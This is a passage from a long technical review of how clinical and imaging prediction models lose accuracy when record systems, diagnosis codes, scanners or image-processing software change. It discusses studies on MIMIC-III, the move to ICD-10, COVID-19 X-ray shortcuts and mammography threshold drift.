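In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system used different database tables and different names for every clinical measurement. For example, heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. The hospital's intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 form MIMIC-III, a database that many researchers use to develop and compare medical prediction models, so a large part of the literature uses data from both systems.

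Most of these researchers could not see when a patient had received care, because the database protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained permission to use the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They selected 21,877 stays of at least 36 hours, each the first intensive-care stay of a patient over 15 years old. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days.

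The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 laboratory results and vital signs, arranged by hour. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing because staff take most measurements only occasionally. The researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last value forward. For each measurement, they also included whether staff had taken it that hour and the time since it was last taken. The models could therefore learn from staff's measurement habits as well as from the results, as in the lactate example.

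They compared four ways of choosing the training data:

- a random split that ignored the year, which was the usual practice
- training on 2001 and 2002 only, then testing on every later year
- training on the year immediately before each test year
- training on all years before each test year

They also compared several ways of representing the measurements. The raw version kept all 181 items separate. In another version, experts converted the items to common units and grouped them into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both became heart rate. The table shows how well models trained on all earlier years predicted death. The drop is the difference between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

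| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process a patient's data in sequence, and GRU-D includes components for handling missing values. For predicting a long stay, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with grouped items.

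This is unusually good evidence of a process shift, because the raw and grouped versions cover the same patients and outcomes and were used with the same kinds of model. A change in the patients or their treatment would have affected both versions, so most of the random forest's loss of 0.29 must come from how the data were represented. A model trained on CareVue records had no training values for item 220045, and item 211 was empty in MetaVision records. A patient on a heart monitor would therefore have appeared in the model's input as someone whose pulse had not been taken.

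The remaining drop of 0.06 is harder to explain. It could reflect real changes in patients or care, or recording changes that the grouping does not capture. For example, the experts combined glucose from finger-prick tests, serum and whole blood into one concept, so if the hospital began using one method more often, the combined values could change slightly even if the patients did not. Some recording changes were also unrelated to the new software. Staff began recording one blood-pressure item much more often in 2004, four years before the switch.

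Most of the raw-item models did not recover quickly after 2008, even though retraining for each new test year added the previous year's records. By 2010 the training data still included about seven years of CareVue records and less than two full years of records from the new system. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Nestor and colleagues also found that models using grouped items did about as well with one year of training data as with ten. A hospital in this position might lose little by discarding its old records, but it would first have to wait for enough new ones.

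Random splits had hidden the problem because they put patients from both systems into both the training and test sets. The model learned that items 211 and 220045 were each associated with death, and every test patient had one or the other. It was never tested on a record format absent from its training data, which a model in a real hospital would have encountered in 2008. The random forest with raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 in a random split, but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With grouped items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. The 0.76 average is somewhat misleading because it combines good years before the switch with very bad ones after it.

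Researchers could have found the switch between record systems without the dates, since the item numbers show which system produced each record. In *Predicting Clinical Outcomes Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems*, Gong, Naumann and colleagues (2017) had already trained models on one system's records and tested them on the other's. However, they used the two systems to represent two different hospitals rather than a change within one hospital over time.

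### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

Heart rate is the same quantity under either item number, so a table matching the item numbers can repair most of the damage. Diagnosis codes are harder to match because a new classification can divide diseases differently. In October 2015, American healthcare providers moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about five times as many diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that 27% of diagnosis codes had a convoluted mapping to the new revision and 3% had none.

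Their data came from MarketScan, a database of American insurance claims, and covered 1,178,997 people with coronary artery disease. They trained models to predict heart failure or stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. Before training, they converted all the old codes to new ones with the official conversion tables, then kept only the first three characters of each code, which stand for a broad category. In the data for predicting heart failure 360 days ahead, this reduced 6,629 different codes to 1,474.

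Even after the conversion, the recorded frequency of some categories roughly doubled or more when the new system came in. These included general medical examinations, chronic ischaemic heart disease and dependence on medical devices. Chronic heart disease doesn't double in a few months, so most of this increase must come from how people used the codes. A conversion table only matches old codes to new ones, so it can't account for changes in how often clinicians and billing staff choose them.

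Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on data from patients up to the end of 2013 and measured its AUROC each month. The AUROC declined gradually, then fell sharply between October and December 2015.

To reduce the loss, they weighted each older patient so that the weighted frequencies of the diagnosis codes matched those in the new records. A second term in the method did the same for a compressed summary of each patient's history. They fitted the weights to records from the last three months of 2015 and tested the resulting models on patients from 2016 onwards.

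Reweighting produced small but consistent gains across six neural networks, two diseases and three prediction windows. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how many of the patients a model flags really are cases, by 0.002 to 0.020. Lee and colleagues matched every case with one control, so guessing would score about 0.5. Accuracy in predicting stroke a year ahead remained close to guessing, at 52% to 53%.

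Reweighting cannot correct for a change in what a record means, such as when clinicians begin using a category for milder cases. The same limit applied in the earlier sepsis example, where the monitors differed.

Models trained only on ICD-9 records still scored about 0.70 to 0.71 on ICD-10 records when predicting heart failure 90 days ahead, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that such models cannot be used for ICD-10 records at all seems too strong. In another experiment, a network trained only on the three months of ICD-10 data had an AUROC of 0.58 for heart failure a year ahead, and adding reweighted ICD-9 records raised it to 0.66. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from having more data.

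### What could have caused the fall in October 2015

The timing makes it harder to attribute the sharp fall to the new codes. The monthly figures use the prediction date, which is 90 to 360 days before the diagnosis that the model tries to predict. A patient with a prediction date in November 2015 would have a history recorded almost entirely in ICD-9, with a few weeks of ICD-10 at the end, and a diagnosis in ICD-10. But the diagnosis would already have been in ICD-10 for prediction dates from October 2014 onwards with the 360-day window, and from July 2015 with the 90-day window.

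If changed labels had been the main cause, performance should have fallen before October. The new codes in patients' most recent visits fit the timing better, since the networks read visits in order and the last few may matter a lot. Another change in the data in late 2015 could also be responsible. For example, a control patient's timeline ends with their last recorded claim, and people who left their insurance plan early may differ from those still enrolled when the data ended. If the mix of these two groups changed over time, the apparent difficulty of the task would change too.

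The labels are still a problem, even if they did not cause the sudden drop. Diagnosis codes determine who enters the coronary artery disease cohort and who counts as having heart failure or a stroke. A model could predict the disease as well as before and still score worse because the new codes identify different people. There was no comparison group of American insurers that kept the old system. Double coding, in which coders label the same visits under both revisions, could have separated the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes. Testing the model on an outcome that does not depend on diagnosis codes, such as death, would also have helped.

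The matched design also makes half of the study's patients cases, a far higher share than in the insured population, so the scores cannot be read as real risks. The study therefore offers little evidence about calibration, which, judging by the earlier coding example, may be the first thing to go wrong. The move to ICD-10 probably harmed these models, but Lee and colleagues' results do not show how it did so or how much of the fall it caused.

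### Mapping, invariant features and pretraining

Researchers disagree about how to protect models from such changes, mainly about whether somebody needs to know what changed. Expert mapping requires that knowledge. It worked well at Beth Israel Deaconess, where the experts knew which items were equivalent, but Nestor and colleagues point out that other record systems would need their own groupings. Two automatic alternatives did less well in their tests. Compressing the raw data into 68 statistical components performed worse than using it uncompressed. Grouping items by the medical terms in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but the performance of the random forest and LSTM did not recover.

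A shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that two institutions record the same things. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* (John, Kors and colleagues, 2022) tested three published models on databases from the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, all in the same data format. One model, developed on British primary-care records with a reported score of 0.84 on a measure equivalent to the AUROC, scored 0.67 to 0.76 elsewhere. The other two fell less, one from 0.81 to between 0.69 and 0.79 and the other from 0.69 to between 0.62 and 0.68. Some of the decline must be due to differences between the patients.

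Mapping has limits, as two of the first model's inputs show. The model treats anyone without a code for current or past smoking as a non-smoker, which may be reasonable where doctors routinely record smoking but wrong where they don't. It also uses a social deprivation score derived from linking British postcodes to census data. That link is no longer available, so nobody can compute the score as the original researchers did, however well the other codes map.

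Another approach is to search for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same in every period, which doesn't require anyone to identify the change. Domain generalization does this with training data from several periods. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses data from the new period, but without outcomes. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation*, using MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. They divided the patients into four periods from 2008 to 2019 and predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

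An ordinary neural network trained on data from 2008 to 2010 worsened most at predicting sepsis, with an AUROC 0.090 lower on patients from 2017 to 2019. The researchers illustrated the possible effect on a ward with 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm set at a predicted risk of 10%. The model would miss four of the 11 cases and raise 25 false alarms if the patients came from the earlier period, but miss five and raise 32 if they came from the later one.

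Training the same kind of network on data up to 2016 reduced this to three missed cases and 29 false alarms. Adding a representative adaptation method gave three missed cases and 28 false alarms. None of the special methods was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. When the researchers tuned these methods, the best settings tended to be ones that made the methods have little effect, and stronger settings did not improve the results.

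This is evidence against the idea that an algorithm can discover by itself what will stay the same, at least with these methods and this amount of data. The experiment did not test the effect of the 2008 switch to a new record system, because all the intensive-care data came from MetaVision. Changes in the patients, their care, how cases were defined or how staff used the software could all have contributed to the loss of performance on sepsis.

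A year later, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, had better results with pretraining. They first trained a network on the histories of up to 1.8 million patients at Stanford to predict which medical codes would appear in a patient's file the next day. They then froze the network and used its summary of each patient as the input to a simple model for each task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of simple model on lists of the codes in each patient's record.

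In the main comparison, the training data ended in 2012 and the latest test patients came from 2017 to 2021. On tasks where performance visibly declined, AUROC fell by an average of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the simpler one. For predicting admission to intensive care, the losses were 3.3% and 8.0%. The averages exclude predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a task on which the pretrained model lost more (7.3%) than the simpler one (4.4%). Calibration results were mixed.

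Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a more complete picture of the patient that depends less on any single code. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show that pretraining can replace mapping. Stanford had already converted its records to a common data format, and the researchers added broader categories to each code from existing medical hierarchies. For example, a code for impacted earwax in both ears also counted as a code for impacted earwax and one for other disorders of the external ear. The network therefore started with much human knowledge about which codes belong together. If a new system had changed all the codes at once and nobody had mapped them, the pretrained network would presumably have performed as badly as Nestor and colleagues' random forest.

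The experiment is also old by the standards of the field. The largest network had 42 million parameters, and the data came from one hospital system. Performance improved with more pretraining data, but the larger datasets also included more recent years, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the amount of data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test of a coding change is *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used Mass General Brigham records from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts within a year among patients with a mental-health diagnosis. The study first grouped the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes into PheCodes, broader categories meant to be clinically meaningful, so it again tests how much of the coding change's effect remains after mapping.

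A model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888 when tested on records from 2020. A model trained only on records up to 2015 had an AUROC of 0.824 on the same test year. Nearly all of the second model's training data predate ICD-10, but they also cover fewer patients and omit four more years of changes in care. In addition, the pandemic had begun by the test year.

Comparing models whose training data ended in 2015 with those whose data ended in 2016 should give more information about the coding change. One established method of combining data from different years had an AUROC of 0.833 with data ending in 2015 and 0.850 with data ending in 2016. ADAPT, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, had AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.869. These small differences suggest that the coding change did only modest harm once the codes were converted to PheCodes. Lee and colleagues saw a much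 sharper break after converting codes one by one and cutting them to three characters. The type of mapping may be part of the reason, but the two studies also differ in their patients, outcomes and models.

ADAPT fits one model to each past year and another to the current year, then uses weighted mixtures of these models to represent possible futures. It discards the mixtures that do badly on held-out data from recent patients. It then looks for the model with the best worst-case result across the remaining mixtures. A hospital needs to keep only the fitted models from earlier years, not the patients' records.

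To measure how fast models age, Xiong and colleagues compare an old model with one trained in the test year, and express the loss as a share of the newer model's advantage over guessing:

A(Δ) = average over t of (AUC_t − AUC_{t−Δ}) / (AUC_t − 0.5)

Here AUC_t is the AUROC of the model trained in year t, and AUC_{t−Δ} is that of a model trained Δ years earlier, both tested on patients from year t. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.85 and the old one 0.815, the loss is 10%. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.65% on average, the model trained on all earlier records 12.1%, and models trained on a single year more than 17%. On patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT lost only 2.64% over two years.

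These are good results, but they depend on the future being roughly a mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures. A coding system unlike any earlier one could pose the same problem. When the researchers introduced a sudden change halfway through their simulated data, models trained before it did worse afterwards with every method, although ADAPT's performance declined more slowly.

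They also report only the AUROC, as many of these studies do, so their results would not show a loss of calibration. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) followed models over nine years. According to Nestor and colleagues, these models largely kept their performance while their calibration got worse.

Moving a model between different kinds of record produces a larger shift, but its causes are harder to separate. *CardioMeta* (2026) reports that a model of diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease performed much worse when moved from NHANES, an American health survey, to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. The survey bases its disease labels on standardised measurements, while the hospital labels come from what staff documented. But the hospital's patients were also older and sicker, so the result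 doesn't show how much of the loss came from documentation. Further training on a limited amount of hospital data recovered a good part of the lost performance.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) argues for modelling the hospital's habits, which most of these remedies treat as a nuisance. "Clinical presence" is the paper's term for the pattern of contact between patients and the health system, including when staff take measurements. Its method, DeepJoint, predicts this pattern together with the patient's survival. In an experiment on patients admitted on weekdays and at weekends, models that ignored the pattern performed worse and transferred less well between the two groups.

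There is a reasonable argument for keeping the record of who got tested. If staff measure lactate mainly in patients who worry them, the recorded values come from an unusually sick group, and a model that doesn't account for this will misinterpret them. Deleting the record doesn't remove the doctors' influence from the remaining results. But weekends and weekdays at the same hospital share a record system and mostly the same rules, so comparing them is a milder test than the arrival of MetaVision or ICD-10.

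Tohyama (2026) reports a contrasting result from a comparison of MIMIC-IV with eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. According to its title, as cited in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), features of the observation process "are associated with larger domain shift" in predicting deaths from sepsis. The two results are compatible, because adding the number of tests to a model as an input is different from modelling why staff ordered them, and habits may vary much more between hospitals than between days of the week. A fair test would evaluate both kinds of model across the same change of record system, using records with their real dates.

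## Scanners, cameras and image-processing software, 2018 to 2026

Medical images also carry traces of the hospital that made them, and no column in the dataset lists these traces. A chest X-ray usually shows a small metal marker that a technician places beside the patient to tell left from right, and these markers differ between hospitals. The pixels also depend on the make of the machine, the image-processing software and how the archive compresses the image. A model trained on such images can appear to detect a disease when it is partly detecting the hospital.

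### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The gap was partly real, because most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. It was also partly due to the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports, which counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

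A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because it included many pairs of patients from different hospitals, as in the earlier hypothetical example of two scanners. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861.

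Zech and colleagues trained another network to test whether it could identify the hospital an image came from. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped but were not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, although the result for each region also depended on surrounding pixels.

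This showed that the images contained the information, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall share of pneumonia cases was 5% in every dataset, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
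|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did better on new images from the same hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. In the two most unequal datasets, predicting the diagnosis from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. Performance on the Indiana images fell as the hospital became more predictive, but this result is less certain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

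Despite the shortcut, there is no sign that pooling harmed performance in Indiana. The model trained on the original data from both hospitals scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 for a model trained only on NIH images and 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai's, though these differences may be chance, given so few cases. The shortcut did inflate the pooled model's test score to 0.931, which would have led a buyer in Indiana to expect far better performance than the model achieved there.

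The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used portable machines made by Konica Minolta, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments apart in all 6,254 test images, and the researchers noticed the reversal only when they later looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could improve its predictions slightly by learning the make of the machine. If the emergency department then bought Konica Minolta machines, such a model would start to overestimate emergency patients' risk of pneumonia.

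### COVID-19 models and the swapped markers

The hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis in the Mount Sinai data, but in many of the datasets researchers assembled in 2020 to detect COVID-19, the source of an image was a perfect clue, because all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so any later change in X-ray equipment or image processing could also serve as a sign of COVID-19.

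The models did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had no visible signs of disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen such signs.

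They then looked for the shortcuts directly. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a model's output, often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. Such maps can be hard to interpret, so the researchers also edited the images. When they swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

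These are single examples, so the sizes of the effects may not be typical. But they are direct evidence that the models used the markers, since the patients' lungs stayed the same.

The usual check for shortcuts, testing a model on another hospital's images, may miss some of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and that this difference was similar in both of their datasets, so a model could use position as a shortcut in both. They concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance, less than the external test alone would suggest.

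Models trained on the Valencian images also did badly elsewhere, even though those images all came from a single region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more targeted way to screen datasets, using networks that each recognise one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If that property alone can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging for careful curation, though a clean result covers only the properties tested.

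### A mammography upgrade in Scotland

Equipment changes have disrupted the ranking of patients less in breast screening, where most problems have involved thresholds. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial system called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening in Grampian, Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron, recommended that anyone scoring at least 0.1117 be recalled for further tests.

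Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold it would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 cases in the test set, whereas the first human reader recalled 5.4%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several kinds of mammography machine, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines in Grampian.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 screens to set a local threshold. Kheiron set it at 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. On each of four machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a certain date and stayed high. The image file headers showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

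This is some of the clearest evidence of a process shift in any field covered so far. The four machines received the upgrade at different times, so an event affecting all of Grampian on one date could not explain the jumps. Mia itself did not change during the study. The human reader's recall rate would probably also have risen if many more of the women had shown signs of cancer, but it did not rise in the same way. Researchers studying the Netflix ratings or the arrival of ICD-10 had only one date and no such comparisons. The Grampian study lacks a set of images processed with both versions, which would have shown how much each woman's score changed.

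Kheiron then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it, and Mia's recall rate in the test set fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Only about 18% of the screens came after the upgrade, so it caused just part of the original excess. Most of the excess must have occurred because the preset threshold did not suit these machines even before the upgrade.

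With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found, or 91.4%, compared with 261 for the first reader. It would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. At the old threshold Mia would have caught 298 of the 303 cancers, so the new ones would have missed 21 more but led to 16,033 fewer recalls. This seems reasonable, because the old threshold would have recalled almost half of the women screened, more than most services could follow up. The new recall rate of 13.0% is still high for a British service, where the acceptable limit is 9% after two readers and arbitration, and de Vries and colleagues suggest combining Mia with human readers.

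### Aligning the scores without diagnoses

De Vries and colleagues needed cases with known outcomes to correct the thresholds, and a screening service may wait years for those. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a method that needs only the model's scores. The group included researchers at Kheiron, and called the method Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It has three steps:

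1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set, from the equipment used to choose the threshold, and on an alignment set from the new equipment. For each set, calculate what share of the scores fall at or below each value.
2. Match scores that have the same rank in their own set. If 95% of reference scores are at or below 0.25, and 95% of the new scores are at or below 0.40, then 0.40 on the new equipment corresponds to 0.25 on the old. Straight lines between the matched points cover the values in between.
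3. Convert every later score from the new equipment in this way, and apply the old threshold to the result.

In symbols, if F_ref(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of scores at or below s in the two sets, the corrected score is

s' = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)).

The conversion does not change how patients from the same machine rank against one another. Like other kinds of recalibration, it would therefore not have restored the accuracy that the pneumonia models lost in Indiana.

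Roschewitz and colleagues trained their own breast-cancer model and chose a threshold on Hologic images at which sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, equalled specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. On machines from three other manufacturers, the AUROC held up, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. Alignment largely restored the balance. For IMS Giotto machines, the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, rose from 0.295 to 0.651. For Siemens and GE machines, it fell by about 0.005, because alignment reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much. That is still useful if a service has chosen its balance deliberately.

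The method needed an alignment set of only 250 cases to correct the balance. With 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases, which many screening sites could collect in days, its results were close to the best possible. The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one point in time onwards. The method used the previous two weeks of scores, at 250 cases a week, and quickly returned the model to its intended balance. A real update may do more than sharpen an image, so the simulation is weaker evidence than a test on the Grampian data would have been.

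This depends on the new patients being similar to the old ones. If the threshold flagged 5% of the reference set, the method makes it flag about 5% of the alignment set, whatever the reason the scores differ. Suppose a model screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, and recalls 90 of those along with 410 healthy women. Later, with the same machine, 400 women in every 10,000 have cancer. If the model is as accurate as before, it should now recall 360 women with cancer and 398 without, 758 in total. Alignment would lower the scores as if the machine had raised them, reducing the number of recalls to 500. The 258 women no longer recalled would be those with the lowest scores among the 758, and some of them would have cancer.

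Cancer rates in a screening programme seldom change that fast, and most scores come from healthy women, so a small rise in disease would distort the alignment only slightly. A change in who attends could matter more. Women at their first screening have higher recall rates, partly because there are no earlier images for comparison, so a month with many first-time attendees should produce more recalls. Eastwood and colleagues' feature-restoration method has the same weakness.

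Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. If a service knows that the share of women with cancer has changed, it can resample the reference set to match. They also suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can check for other causes. In Grampian, the obvious check would have been the software version in the image header.

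### Software versions across Britain

Grampian's situation was not unusual. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues collected header data from 28 medical physics departments on 498 British mammography systems, covering January 2023 to February 2024. The table shows how many workstation software versions, and how many image-processing versions or settings, they found for each machine model.

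| Model | Systems | Software versions | Image-processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

A national threshold for a single AI product would therefore have to work with 36 combinations of model and software version, before counting local settings. Centres also chose different radiation doses, which affect how grainy the image is. Doses on Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. One centre used a processing profile that carried its own name, with settings found nowhere else in the audit.

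One department's archive shows that it had between two and six software versions in use across its 26 Hologic systems at any one time from 2011 to 2024. Some versions lasted a year or two, while one was still in use after ten years. A screening service can't always undo an upgrade that turns out badly.

The audit measured how much the equipment varied. Its images showed a plastic test object rather than patients, and Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI system on them, so the audit does not show how much this variation affected AI. Some updates may change nothing that matters to a model, but the release notes for Hologic software list changes to the X-ray dose for small breasts, the brightness around implants and the appearance of the skin's edge, any of which could plausibly affect a model's score.

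Even for the most closely studied upgrade, the software version is uncertain. Mackenzie and colleagues say that the Grampian machines moved to version 1.10.0.412 and recalls rose about fourfold, while De Vries and colleagues reported a move from 1.7 to 1.8 and a threefold rise. The version matters to a hospital checking whether it runs the same software, since a version numbered 1.8 was still in use in the audit's archive in 2024.

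Developers could get around the problem by training models on raw detector data, before software prepares the image for human eyes. Mackenzie and colleagues favour this because raw images contain more information and change less often. However, hospitals rarely keep raw images, so developers would have to persuade screening services to store them and then wait years for the outcomes. New detectors and dose settings would still affect the data.

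### Google's system in live use

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the study also counted cancers that appeared during the following 39 months.

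Results were mostly consistent across manufacturers but differed between two Hologic models. Google's system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Mia's threshold, calibrated earlier on machines that included the Lorad Selenia, had also failed on the Selenia Dimensions. Two systems from different companies therefore recalled too many women on the same newer machine, which makes an isolated defect in either system less likely. The women imaged on the two machines may also have differed, so Google's comparison is less conclusive than the before-and-after record in Grampian.

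Kelly and colleagues then ran the system live at 12 sites in two of the services, in late 2023 and early 2024. It analysed 9,266 cases but did not affect anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds on older data, mostly from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

The team had aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, so it raised the thresholds. At the first service the system's rate fell to 6.7%, two points above the reader's 4.7%. One adjustment was not enough at the other service, where the system's rate fell only to 10% and the reader's was also 4.7%. The problem was not visible in the AUROC for individual breasts, which was 0.98 in both the earlier data and the live study when the team applied the same definition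 of cancer to each.

New machines were one likely cause of the extra recalls, but Kelly and colleagues name others. Human readers had become more selective since 2016, especially at the second service, which accounted for part of the widening gap. The mix of patients also varied from week to week, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the adjustment than before it. The study can't show how much each cause contributed.

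The team used the recall rate because it did not yet know which women had cancer. This is practical for a new deployment, but it has the same weakness as aligning the scores. A real rise in cancer would also raise the recall rate, and a team that responded by raising the threshold would miss some of the extra cases.

### Camera traces in general vision models

The problem also affects ordinary photographs and models not built for medicine. Many image programs rely on a visual encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content should have similar embeddings, so a search engine can find matches by comparing them. Developers often use a published encoder without further training, so their programs inherit whatever it has learned about cameras.

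*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 encoders. Some had learned from images with category labels, others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, from matching images with captions, and the rest from images alone.

The researchers used probing to find out what the embeddings contained. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict a property of an image, such as the camera's make, from its embedding. If the classifier does better than chance on new images, the embeddings must contain information related to that property.

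A classifier could guess the camera make from the subject of the photograph, since people who photograph birds, for instance, might prefer certain cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each image, leaving only a border. With that much covered, the encoders could no longer recognise objects in a standard test. The researchers also made sure no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets.

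Guessing among nine makes would be right 11.1% of the time. Classifiers using any of the caption-trained encoders were right more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. Some of this accuracy may have come from the subject rather than the camera, because the border of a photograph could still show a strip of sky or grass that gives clues about the subject. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the subject does provide clues and that the mask removed at least some of them.

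Traces of later processing were much stronger. The researchers saved each image with one of six combinations of JPEG compression settings. All six were within the range of normal use, and the resulting images were often impossible to tell apart by eye. A classifier using the output of some caption-trained encoders identified the combination more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

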